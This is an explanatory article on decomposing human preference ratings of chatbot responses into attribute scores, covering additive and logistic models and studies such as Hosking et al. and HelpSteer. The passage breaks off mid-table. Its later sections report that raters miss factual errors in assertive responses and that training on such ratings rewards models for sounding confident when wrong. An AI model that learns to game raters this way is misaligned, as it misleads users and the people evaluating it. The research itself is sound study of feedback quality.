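# Decomposing overall human preference judgments into attribute scores

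## How an overall judgment is split into attribute scores

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, depend on people to judge what those systems write. A person either picks the better of two responses to the same prompt or scores a single response, say from 1 to 5. Both are overall judgments (researchers also say "holistic") because the person judges the response as a whole. Developers use large collections of these judgments to rank models and to train them. For training, they often build a reward model, a second model that learns from the human judgments how to score new responses, so that people don't have to read everything the first model writes during training.

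An attribute is one property of a response that raters score separately, such as its correctness, its length or how assertive it sounds. Many studies collect attribute scores alongside overall judgments and try to explain the judgments using the scores, usually by fitting a weight to each attribute and adding up the weighted scores. The method is much older than chatbots. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with many features, have a theory of when such a sum is valid, and psychologists have studied for decades how well such sums imitate expert judges. Both bodies of work apply to AI responses because the arithmetic is the same.

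### Why developers ask for one verdict

The best-known collection of overall judgments comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website. A visitor types any prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for the better one before learning which models wrote them. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) count about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024. They chose votes over a grading rubric (a written list of criteria, each scored separately) because they wanted the task to be easy and judged it difficult to set a consistent rubric for so many different people, who can vote without agreeing on what makes a response good.

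A vote for response A over response B doesn't show why the voter preferred A. A may have been correct where B was wrong, or it may have been longer or friendlier, and two people who chose A for opposite reasons leave identical records. A developer who trains a model on these votes cannot tell from them whether the model is becoming more accurate or more long-winded. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, a study of how evaluators combine criteria scores into an overall score, Kitch and Shah (2026) argue for collecting both. Criteria scores show what went into a decision, and they make it harder for an evaluator to rely on a gut feeling and miss something relevant.

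An overall judgment can also leave out information that the judge had. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 review of research on expert judgment by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, describes a medical case. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded several features of each, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features that the same doctors had coded did predict survival once a statistician combined them by regression.

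### The additive model, for ratings and for choices

Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for a response's scores on n attributes. An additive model of a rating has the form

rating = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where c is a constant and each f turns one attribute's score into a contribution. The contribution of length depends on length alone, whatever the other scores are. In the simplest additive model, the weighted sum, every contribution is a weight times the score, so that the rating is c + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. A weight is then the change in the rating when one attribute rises by a point and the others stay put. Researchers find the weights by least squares, which means choosing them so that the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings add up to as little as possible.

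The weighted sum is a special case of the additive model. Kitch and Shah cite interviews about who should get priority for a donated kidney, in which half of the 20 participants applied thresholds or other non-linear steps to the facts of a case. An additive model can represent a threshold on one attribute, because f may be a step function, but a weighted sum cannot. Neither model can represent a rule such as "count warmth only if the answer is correct", because it involves an interaction, meaning that the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another, or on the prompt.

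For a choice between two responses there is no rating to predict, only a winner. Logistic regression handles this by turning a weighted sum into a probability. Take the difference between A and B on each attribute, weight the differences and add them:

D = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

When D is 0, each response has a one-half probability of being preferred. The probability of preferring the higher-scoring response is 73% when D is 1 and 88% when D is 2. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1.5 and polish a weight of 0.5. Comparing a plain correct response with a polished wrong one gives D = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 people will prefer the correct one. Anything the two responses share, most importantly the prompt, cancels out of D. A prompt can therefore affect the choice in this model only through an interaction,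 for instance if length has one weight for requests to summarise and another for requests to explain.

The Bradley-Terry model, which Chiang and colleagues use to rank chatbots, is the same formula without the attributes. Each model m has a single strength ξₘ, and the probability that m beats m′ is 1 / (1 + e^(ξₘ′ − ξₘ)). Fitting means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences in strength matter, so researchers can set one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it. These differences add. If X beats Y 73% of the time and Y beats Z 73% of the time, each difference is 1, so the difference between X and Z is 2 and X should beat Z 88% of the time. The formula has no terms for the qualities of a response, but researchers can add them, as the operators of Chatbot Arena later did for style.

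### When a sum is exact

According to decision analysts, whether a person's preferences can be written as a sum of attribute scores depends on preferential independence. A subset of the attributes is preferentially independent of the others if the person's preferences over that subset stay the same whatever levels the others are fixed at. If this is true of every subset, the attributes are mutually preferentially independent.

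Suppose responses are scored on correctness, warmth and length. A judge compares two short responses, one more correct and the other warmer, and prefers the more correct one. Independence requires the judge to make the same choice if both responses are long. A judge who prefers the more correct response when both are short but the warmer one when both are long violates independence.

If an overall judgment is a sum of attribute scores, the attributes are preferentially independent. When A and B have the same length, for example, length adds the same amount to both totals, so its level cannot affect which one is preferred. The economist Gérard Debreu proved the more surprising converse in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set it out for decision analysts in their 1976 textbook. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute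 Value Functions*, give the usual short statement that, with three or more attributes, an additive value function exists if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. A value function is any assignment of numbers to options that always gives the preferred option the higher number.

The short statement leaves out some technical conditions that matter for data on AI responses. The version in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) requires preferences to be complete (the judge can compare any two options) and transitive (a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Preferences must also be continuous, which rules out sudden jumps, and each attribute must vary on a scale without gaps, as length in metres does. At least three of the attributes must affect somebody's preference. Under these conditions, the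 contributions are fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit.

With only two attributes, independence is no longer enough, so Wakker adds the Thomsen condition. Here (a, t) is an option with level a on the first attribute and t on the second. If the judge is indifferent between (a, t) and (b, s), and also between (b, u) and (c, t), then the judge must be indifferent between (a, u) and (c, s). This always holds when the overall judgment is a sum of attribute scores, because each indifference means two sums are equal. Adding the first two equations and cancelling the shared terms gives the third.

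Wakker notes that when scales have a finite number of steps, the exact conditions for writing an overall judgment as a sum of attribute scores form an infinite sequence of axioms, with no straightforward way to test them. Attribute scores of AI responses nearly always use such scales, as with ticks or marks out of five. Independence is still necessary for a sum, so a clear violation rules one out, but finding no violation does not prove that a sum exists.

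The theorem also applies to one consistent judge, whereas preference datasets pool many. If each judge's rating is a weighted sum of the same scores, the average rating is also a weighted sum of those scores, with the judges' weights averaged. Pooling choices does not preserve the logistic model in this way, because an average of different logistic curves is not itself a logistic curve.

Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to this theory for decisions with several criteria, call independence an almost universally accepted hypothesis but add that counterexamples are easy to find. For example, most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Adding a score for the wine to a score for the dish cannot reproduce these preferences.

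### A sum that predicts well and describes badly

A small invented example has the same structure as the wine. A judge rates four answers to a factual question:

| | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 4 |
| Wrong | 1 | 2 |

Polished writing raises the score of a correct answer by one point and lowers that of a wrong answer by one point, perhaps because a polished error is more likely to mislead readers.

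If the four cases are equally common, the best additive model gives correctness 3 points, because correct answers average 4.5 and wrong ones 1.5. It gives polish 0, because polished and plain answers both average 3. The model predicts 4.5 for every correct answer and 1.5 for every wrong one, so each prediction is off by half a point. The squared errors add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1. The squared deviations of the ratings from their mean of 3 add up to 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10, so the model explains 90% of the variance.

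Polish moves every one of this judge's ratings by one point, but a researcher could easily report that the judge does not care about polish, because 90% is a very good fit by the usual standards of such studies. A good fit is weak evidence that a judgment is additive, since one dominant attribute can produce a good fit by itself.

The interaction is just as hard to see in choices between pairs. Four answers make six pairs. In four of them, one answer is correct and the other wrong, and the additive model always picks the answer the judge preferred. In the other two, the answers are equally correct, and the model picks the preferred answer in only one of the two pairs, whatever fixed weight it gives polish. Its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs for which it picks the response the judge preferred, is 5 in 6. On a test made up only of equally correct pairs, half of them with two wrong answers,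 its accuracy would be only 50%.

The fitted weight is also unstable. Suppose a better chatbot gets 80% of its answers right, with polish as common as before. The weight on polish is now 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and the share of variance explained is still about 90%. Someone comparing the two studies might conclude that people had come to value polish, even though the judge rates answers the same way as before.

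### Interactions that vanish when the scale is stretched

Some interactions between attributes come from the rating scale rather than the underlying preferences. Suppose another judge gives a plain wrong answer 1 point, a polished wrong one 2, a plain correct one 2 and a polished correct one 4. Polish adds one point to a wrong answer and two to a correct one, so the ratings are not additive. Taking base-2 logarithms changes the ratings to 0, 1, 1 and 2. Polish now adds one point in both cases, so the interaction is gone, while the order of the four answers is unchanged.

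In an example from Smith and Dyer, the value of a life is health quality, times the square root of its length in years, times a factor for consumption. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that taking the exponential likewise turns a sum into a product, and that both forms give the same ranking. It is therefore impossible to tell from rankings alone which form is the real one.

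No order-preserving change to the rating scale can make the polish example additive. In an additive model, polish would have to make the same contribution in both rows of the table. That contribution must be positive in the first row, where 5 is above 4, and negative in the second, where 1 is below 2, and an order-preserving change leaves both comparisons as they are. A reversal like this is a failure of preferential independence, and it rules out an additive model on any scale.

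Another option is to change the attributes. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors blame failures of independence on a poor choice of attributes. In the example, one can replace polish with "manner suited to content", which scores 1 for a polished correct answer or a plain wrong one and 0 otherwise. The ratings are then exactly 1 + 3 × correctness + 1 × suitability. But nobody can score suitability without first deciding whether the answer is correct, so the scorer now has to account for the interaction that the formula leaves out.

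Scores can be stretched freely only if they represent nothing more than an order. When people interpret the size of the gaps, or score attributes separately and add the scores, they need a further condition that Smith and Dyer call difference independence. It requires that an improvement on one attribute count for the same amount at every level of the others. In their example of health and lifespan, preferential independence holds but difference independence does not, because better health is worth more to someone with longer to live.

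If quality of health runs from 0.2 to 1, a person asked for the halfway point naturally answers 0.6, but the halfway point that fits the additive ranking is about 0.45. Adding up scores based on the natural answers can produce absurd rankings. With lifespans from 0 to 50 years, equal weights and consumption held fixed, such a sum puts half a year in perfect health (0.55) above ten years at a quality of 0.5 (0.41), although the ten years have more than twice the value under the person's own formula. Smith and Dyer observe that practitioners score attributes separately "all the time" without mentioning this assumption. Totaling the marks in a rubric for AI responses relies on the same assumption.

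Logistic regression on choices also assumes a particular scale. The sum D is in log-odds, so an interaction term that looks real on that scale might shrink if a different curve related D to choice probability, but a reversal of preference would remain.

### What research on expert judges found

Simple sums still predicted extremely well in practice. Dawes traces the idea to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later Vice President of the United States, proposed using linear models to find out what is on the mind of a corn judge. In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman called a weighted sum that reproduces a judge's verdicts a "paramorphic" representation, meaning that it simulates the judgments whether or not the judge actually adds things up. In 1979 Dawes called such representations extremely successful, at least where more of each attribute was always better or always worse.

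In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinical psychologists looked at personality test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, each a set of 11 scores, and predicted whether the patient would be diagnosed with psychosis or neurosis. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's predictions. For 26 of the 29, the sum predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist did. The usual explanation is that the sum weighs the scores as the psychologist does, but without the day-to-day inconsistency.

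Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested that explanation in 1974 by choosing weights at random. They kept only the direction of each attribute, put the attributes on a common scale, and drew ten thousand sets of weights for each problem. Dawes reports the average correlation between prediction and outcome for each method:

| What was predicted | Judges | Sums fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
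|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
| Value of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

Random weights predicted outcomes such as grades or diagnoses about as well as weights taken from the experts, and equal weights beat both. These results do not show how closely a weighted sum follows the judge's own verdicts, but the reason for them applies there too. Predictions barely change when the weights do, as long as no sign flips. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at .80. Dawes borrows the term "flat maximum" for this. Predicting preference data well therefore does not show that the fitted weights are right,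 since quite different weights might have predicted nearly as well.

Experimenters assigned each ellipse a value from its size i, eccentricity j and grayness k by the formula ij + jk + ik, which contains only interactions. An equally weighted sum of i, j and k still correlated .97 with the true values, but no rescaling would make the formula additive. At a grayness of 1, an ellipse of size 1 and eccentricity 8 is worth 17, and one of size 3 and eccentricity 4 is worth 19. At a grayness of 3, the first is worth 35 and the second 33, so their order reverses. More of each property always raises the value, so every attribute passes the test of independence when taken alone, and the failure appears only in the trade-off between two attributes.

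However, Dawes attributes the success of sums to experts who pick the right attributes and code them so that more is always better or always worse. Polish, in the invented example, does not meet that condition. Coding can change whether judges or models predict better. In the one published case Dawes knew of in which judges beat the sums fitted to them, 43 loan officers predicted bankruptcies from five financial ratios, and 77% of the officers did better than their models. Goldberg rescaled the ratios, several of which had highly skewed distributions, and then 72% of the models did better than the officers.

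Even when preference rises with every attribute, a weighted sum can fit badly. Kitch and Shah prove that for some such preference functions, the best weighted sum, and even the best additive model with curves, has errors as bad as random guessing up to a constant factor. These are worst cases, and the ellipses show that a formula with interactions need not be one. It makes sense to check whether the relationship is linear, but few researchers do. Kitch and Shah cite a survey of one biomedical journal, in which only 15 of 83 papers whose conclusions depended on a linear model had checked this directly.

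### Correlated attributes, the halo effect and the noise ceiling

Attributes of real responses are often correlated, since a language model that gets the facts right often writes well too. If correct and wrong answers were equally common in the earlier table of ratings, and 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones were polished, then polished answers would average 4.2 and plain ones 2.4. Polish would appear to add 1.8 points, but its weight would drop back to 0 once correctness was included in the fitted model. A study that never scored correctness would therefore report that polish adds 1.8 points.

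When two attributes are very highly correlated, we can't tell from the data how much each contributed to the overall judgment. Dawes describes an extreme case from 1974, when the Denver police wanted a new bullet and ballistics experts rated the candidates on three qualities. Two of them, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders, were almost perfectly correlated. Any split of a given weight between those two would have ranked the bullets in almost the same way, so no record of choices could have shown which of them the chooser cared about. Weights are also hard to estimate from small samples. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per attribute to predict new cases better than equal weights.

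The halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression influences their ratings of separate qualities. For example, a reader who finds an error in an answer may also mark down its style. This makes attribute scores correlate even when the properties themselves do not. Researchers have measured such effects in crowdworkers' ratings of language model output. If the overall impression influences every attribute score, an additive model that predicts the impression from those scores is partly regressing the impression on itself, so it will fit very well but its weights will mean little. Using separate raters for the attributes and the overall judgment reduces this problem but mixes two people's standards.

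Finally, people disagree with one another, and with themselves on another day, and no model of the response can predict that disagreement. It limits the accuracy any model can reach, and this limit is called the noise ceiling. If 70 of 100 people prefer A to B, the best a model can do on that pair is always answer A, which is right 70% of the time. On a test made up of such pairs, 65% accuracy is close to the best possible. Dawes reports that when several faculty members in a university department rated each of 111 graduate students, differences between students accounted for 67% of the variation in the ratings. The remaining third was disagreement about the same student, which no list of the student's attributes could have explained.

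Random variation in a judge's ratings limits how much any model can explain, which changes how good a model's fit looks. Suppose random variation with a variance of 1 is added to the judge's rating of each of the four answers. The systematic differences between the answers have a variance of 2.5, so a perfect model would explain 2.5 out of 3.5, or 71%. The additive model would explain 64%, which looks mediocre against 100% but close to the best possible against 71%, though the model gives polish a weight of zero in either case.

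## Crowdworkers' quality ratings regressed on ten kinds of error

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what people's overall ratings of language model output capture. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each response, and another group marked the same responses for ten kinds of error. The researchers then fitted a weighted sum of the errors to the overall ratings. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight, while factual errors had a small one. When the researchers checked some of the responses themselves, they found far more factual errors than the crowdworkers had marked, especially in responses that sounded confident.

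### Ten error types and one rating

The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions based on a specification, or instructions for everyday tasks. Four models responded: Falcon 40B, MPT 30B, and a small and a large version of Command, a commercial model from Cohere, where Blunsom and Bartolo worked. The human-written text that came with each dataset served as a fifth response, making 900 outputs in all.

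The raters were crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. One group saw a prompt with two responses and rated each response from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), by whatever criteria they thought important. The other group answered yes or no to ten questions about each response:

- Harmfulness: is it unsafe or likely to offend?
- Fluency: does it contain grammar or spelling mistakes?
- Scope: does it act like a person, or offer to do things a chatbot cannot do?
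- Repetition: does it repeat itself?
- Refusal: does it turn down a reasonable request?
- Formatting: does it ignore format or length requirements?
- Relevance: does it go off topic?
- Factuality: is it factually wrong, whatever the request said?
- Inconsistency: does it misrepresent information in the request, as when a summary changes what the article said?
- Contradiction: does it contradict itself?

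Four people from each group judged every output. The researchers averaged the four ratings and took the most common answer for each error type.

Different people rated overall quality and marked errors, so that one person's general impression could not influence both. To test the effect of this, the researchers also asked the people marking errors for an overall rating. In almost every case, these ratings correlated more strongly with the errors than the other group's ratings did. The researchers call this priming, because people who have just gone through a checklist rate the response with it in mind. Studies that collect attribute scores and overall ratings from the same person, as PRISM does, may therefore overstate how much the attributes matter to someone reading normally.

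### What a weight of zero means

Hosking and colleagues fitted the weights by Lasso regression, a method that the statistician Robert Tibshirani published in 1996. Lasso works like least squares but adds a penalty for the size of each weight. In its usual form it minimises

½ × (average squared gap) + α × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

An attribute gets a weight of exactly zero if it doesn't improve the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty. The researchers set α, which controls the size of the penalty, to 0.01.

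The regression gave weights to six of the ten error types. Refusal lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered them much less, so the researchers concluded that a single overall score is likely to hide both kinds of error. When they refitted the model with each error type left out in turn, the other weights barely changed.

It would be easy to read a zero weight as a sign that raters didn't care about that error, but rarity can also produce a zero. Suppose an error type occurs in a share p of the outputs, lowers the rating by d points on average, and is uncorrelated with the other types. If errors are coded as 0 or 1, its Lasso weight is d − α / (p(1 − p)), or zero if that is negative. The rarer the error, the more Lasso subtracts. Averaging the error rates that Hosking and colleagues list for the five sources gives these thresholds:

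| Error type | Share of outputs marked | Average drop in rating needed to get any weight |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.3% | 3.6 points |
| Scope | 0.7% | 1.5 points |
| Fluency | 1.1% | 0.9 points |
| Contradiction | 1.6% | 0.7 points |
| Refusal | 1.9% | 0.5 points |
| Inconsistency | 5.7% | 0.2 points |
| Factuality | 6.0% | 0.2 points |

The largest possible drop on a five-point scale is 4 points, so harmful responses were so rare that they could hardly have received a weight however much raters disliked them. Hosking and colleagues also give rarity as the explanation, saying that the unweighted types occurred in less than 1% of outputs and that they would expect harm and fluency to affect ratings in general. Their own figures are slightly higher for some types. *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training* (Hosking, 2024) lists scope, fluency and harmfulness as having no weight,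 and fluency errors occurred in 1.1% of outputs. The remaining unweighted type must be contradiction, formatting, relevance or repetition, and even the rarest of these, contradiction, occurred in 1.6%. None of the prompts asked for anything unsafe, so the zero weight for harmfulness doesn't show how people would react to a dangerous answer.

The penalty shrinks the weight on refusal more than the weight on factuality, because refusals are rarer, so it cannot explain why refusal has the larger weight. But only about 17 of the 900 outputs were refusals, so the largest weight in the study is estimated from very few cases.

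Hosking and colleagues report the weights but not how much of the variation in ratings they explain, so we can't tell how well a sum of errors predicts overall quality. They also fitted no interactions, so a factual error lowers the predicted rating by the same amount in a summary as in a recipe. Annotators could only answer yes or no, so a wrong date counts as much as an invented ingredient.

### Responses to a different prompt

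To check that annotators were paying attention, the researchers included distractor pairs, in which one response came from the same model but answered a different prompt. For example, an annotator might see a question about making sloe gin with two responses, a recipe for it and instructions for changing a tyre. The tyre instructions are irrelevant but may be accurate.

Annotators gave the distractor the lower overall rating more than 97% of the time. They correctly marked distractors as less relevant and less consistent with the request, and no worse on repetition, refusal or formatting. However, they marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the distractors, although neither depends on the prompt. Under the written instructions, correct but irrelevant information should not be marked as either error.

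Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators' first impressions of a response influenced their answers about specific errors. This is the halo effect, which psychologists have documented in human ratings for a century. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work on it from 1920. Some annotators may also have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "not the right answer to this question". In both cases, the factuality marks partly measure something other than factual accuracy.

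The halo did not affect every error type. Refusals are easy to see, but checking a fact takes effort. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, annotators agreed at 0.94 on refusal and 0.64 on factuality. They probably did little checking. They received £0.60 for marking errors in a pair of responses, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker had less than three minutes to read a prompt and two responses, look up any doubtful facts, and go through the list of errors twice.

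Factuality got a small weight, even though any distortion from the halo effect probably raised it. People in both groups reacted to the same responses, so a response that made a bad impression would tend to get both a low rating and a mark for factual errors.

### Errors in confident responses

Hosking and colleagues suspected that tone would affect the error marks too. They generated 1,500 new outputs, replacing the human-written texts with responses from Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta. They used hidden instructions in the prompts to request one of four styles: authoritative and persuasive; cautious, as if unfamiliar with the topic; simple, as if speaking to a child; or technical, as if written by an expert. They also generated outputs with no style instruction for comparison.

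A new group of crowdworkers rated how assertive and how complex each output was. The ratings changed as intended, although they also rated simple responses as less assertive. Because the instructions might change how many errors the models made, the researchers also checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. They describe their own annotations as a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate of the true error rates.

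The percentages of outputs marked as containing an error, leaving out refusals, were:

| Style | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowd | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less assertive | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| More assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simpler | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
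| More complex | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

The researchers found nearly five times as many factual errors as the crowd did in outputs written with no instruction, and eleven times as many in those written with the assertive instruction. A developer who relied on the crowd's marks would conclude that the assertive style was the most accurate of the first three and the cautious style the least, which is the reverse of what the researchers found.

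The researchers' percentages come from only about 60 outputs per style. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two outputs, so we cannot tell whether assertive responses contained more errors. It is safer to conclude that they did not contain noticeably fewer, although crowdworkers marked half as many errors in them. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, and the researchers think they contained fewer errors because they made fewer factual claims.

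Complexity did not have the same effect. The crowd marked factuality errors at nearly the same rate in simple and complex responses, although the researchers found fewer errors in the complex ones. Hosking concludes that complexity doesn't seem to bias annotators. This is reasonable for factuality but not for repetition, which the crowd marked in 3.2% of complex responses and the researchers in 15.2%. For responses generated with no instruction, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%.

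The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Crowdworkers marked more formatting and relevance errors as a result, because a refusal does not follow the requested format or discuss the topic. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison above, and say that including them doesn't significantly change their conclusions. But a weight on tone would assume that the other attributes stay fixed, whereas the instruction changed both the tone and the rate of refusal, which is the error with the largest weight. If a refusal lowers a rating by two points, 20 more refusals in every 100 responses lower the average rating by 0.4 points, and a weight on assertiveness would not include that drop.

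### How tone can matter without having a weight

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, and complexity 0.53. Hosking and colleagues say the causal direction is hard to determine, because assertive responses may really be better or people may perceive good responses as more assertive. The wording of the question makes the second explanation more plausible. It was labelled "persuasiveness" and asked how assertive and persuasive the response was. A person who thinks a response is good will probably also find it persuasive.

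Assertiveness could also raise ratings by making errors harder to notice. Suppose raters don't care about tone itself and take two points off whenever they notice a factual error, but they notice the error in 60% of hesitant wrong answers and only 20% of confident ones. A wrong answer then loses 1.2 points on average if it sounds hesitant and 0.4 points if it sounds confident.

Rewriting a hesitant wrong answer in a confident tone would raise its rating by 0.8 points. But if we regress the ratings on tone and the errors that raters noticed, the weight on a noticed error is −2 and the weight on tone is 0, so we would wrongly conclude that tone doesn't matter.

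Using actual errors instead of noticed ones does not solve the problem. If half the answers are wrong, and half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones sound confident, the best additive model gives an actual error a weight of −0.8 and a confident tone a weight of +0.4. This model predicts that a confident tone adds 0.4 points to every answer, when it adds nothing to correct answers and 0.8 to wrong ones. The effect of tone is an interaction when the regression uses actual errors, and is already included in the attribute scores when it uses noticed ones.

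This effect is probably small on average in Hosking and colleagues' data. The crowd marked factual errors in 7.1% of cautious responses and 2.2% of assertive ones. If every noticed error lowered the rating by a full point, the average ratings would differ by only 0.05 points, which cannot account for much of a correlation of 0.68. The effect would be larger on prompts that models often get wrong. Training on such ratings also rewards a model for sounding sure when it is wrong. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Command at the same level of rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models also differ in other ways.

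Missed errors also reduce the weight on factuality itself. Suppose 20% of responses contain a factual error and annotators mark 4% of responses. If every mark is right, one in six of the unmarked responses still contains an error, so the fitted weight is about 83% of an error's actual effect on the rating. If only half the marks are right, the weight falls to about 31% of that effect. Accuracy that low is plausible. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), a study of people and models marking errors and other features in text, reports a manual review that judged only 45.3% of 108 human annotations correct. The small weight on factuality could therefore mean that raters didn't mind factual errors, that they didn't notice them, or that the people marking errors marked the wrong responses.

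### Later tests of tone and accuracy

Hosking and colleagues' instructions changed what the responses said as well as how they sounded. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, avoided this by swapping words to change the tone. They took a model's step-by-step explanations of moral judgments about pictured situations, planted errors in most of them, and randomly gave each a hedged tone ("might", "perhaps"), a neutral one or a confident one ("definitely", "obvious"). Each of 800 people saw one explanation, and 50.4% reported an error when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. These shares include false alarms, because people also flagged 15.5% of the explanations without a planted error, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms.

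Tone had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the model's verdict or trusted the model, both of which they rated from 1 to 7. But this result fits a small effect that works through missed errors as well as it fits no effect. Among people who saw a flawed explanation, those who missed the error rated trust 1.13 points higher and agreement 0.78 points higher than those who noticed it. A ten-percentage-point drop in the share who notice an error should therefore raise average trust by about 0.11 and agreement by about 0.08. The actual differences between confident and hedged wording were 0.14 and 0.08, too small for a study of this size to distinguish from zero. This check is rough because the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed the error.

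Newer models still sound sure when they are wrong. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models from 2024 to say how certain they were when answering exam questions in five languages. When GPT-4o expressed strong certainty, it was wrong 15% of the time, and the two Llama 3.1 models were wrong 39% and 49% of the time. Bilingual participants relied heavily on confidently worded answers in every language. Rathi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people relied more on plain answers with no expression of certainty than on emphatic ones. If so, assertiveness lacks the property that Dawes thought made weighted sums work, which is that more of an attribute is always better.

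People also miss factual errors for reasons other than tone. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed an attention check on long texts, although the researchers had designed it to be simple and visible. Hosking and colleagues' distractors were easier to catch because a response to the wrong prompt is obvious, and annotators rated them lower more than 97% of the time. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), experts reviewed 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled as consistent with their sources. With a language model suggesting possible errors, they found inconsistencies in 128.

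Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, offer an explanation for labels like these. By definition, a summary is faithful to its source only if every sentence is, so a single unsupported sentence should fail it. They suspected that people pass summaries that are mostly right. They had five language models score each sentence of summaries from four datasets, then compared the human label for the whole summary with the average and the lowest of its sentence scores. The average matched the human labels better than the lowest score did for all five models on two datasets, and for three of the five on the other two.

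Model errors alone could produce this pattern, because one false alarm changes the lowest score much more than the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a person check 492 sentences, and found that the models' error rates were low enough to rule this out. They also looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. A reviewer checked 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 contained real errors. This means that a score for a single attribute can itself be an overall judgment, in which good sentences make up for bad ones.

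Hosking and colleagues suggest trained and better-rewarded annotators, or several annotators per response with careful aggregation, as partial remedies. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), experts judging long answers to medical questions agreed more on correctness when they marked smaller pieces of text, but not reliably more on relevance or on whether the answer communicated risks. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports that on a first pass, annotators checking medical answers for factual errors miss both major and minor errors that later reviewers confirm. Further passes therefore help, but the reviewers may still disagree with one another.

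## Five attribute ratings and a separate preference in the HelpSteer datasets

Hosking and colleagues had one group of people rate overall quality and another group mark errors. For its HelpSteer datasets, NVIDIA had the same annotators rate both overall quality and individual attributes. Correctness predicts the overall rating in these datasets so well that the other attributes add almost nothing to the prediction. Much of this predictive power probably comes from how NVIDIA defined the attributes and from having each person score all of them.

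### Correctness and the other attributes

For the first dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, collected 10,459 prompts and had one NVIDIA model write four responses to each. About 200 annotators in the United States scored the responses from 0 to 4 on five scales:

- Helpfulness: how useful and helpful the overall response is.
- Correctness: whether it is free of mistakes and covers everything the instruction required.
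- Coherence: whether it is clear, consistent and free of repetition.
- Complexity: whether a child could follow the language or only an expert.
- Verbosity: how wordy it is.

Wang and colleagues regressed helpfulness on the other four scores by least squares, using the 37,120 responses that passed their quality checks. The regression explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone had a correlation of 0.8525 with helpfulness, and squaring that gives 72.7%, so coherence, complexity and verbosity together added about 0.3 percentage points. All four attributes were statistically significant, but with 37,000 responses even a negligible contribution can be. The researchers mention no interaction terms.

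Coherence looks important by itself, with a correlation of 0.63. It can add so little to the regression only if coherence scores correlate with correctness scores at between 0.7 and 0.8. Incoherent responses may in fact contain more mistakes, but a single annotator scored all five attributes of a response, so a halo effect could also explain the correlation between the two scores.

The second dataset, described in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), has more careful ratings. It contains two responses to each of 10,681 prompts, most of them shared by ChatGPT users. At least three annotators scored every response, and the researchers kept the scores of the three who agreed most. They measured agreement by quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

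| Attribute | Agreement, first round | Agreement, final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
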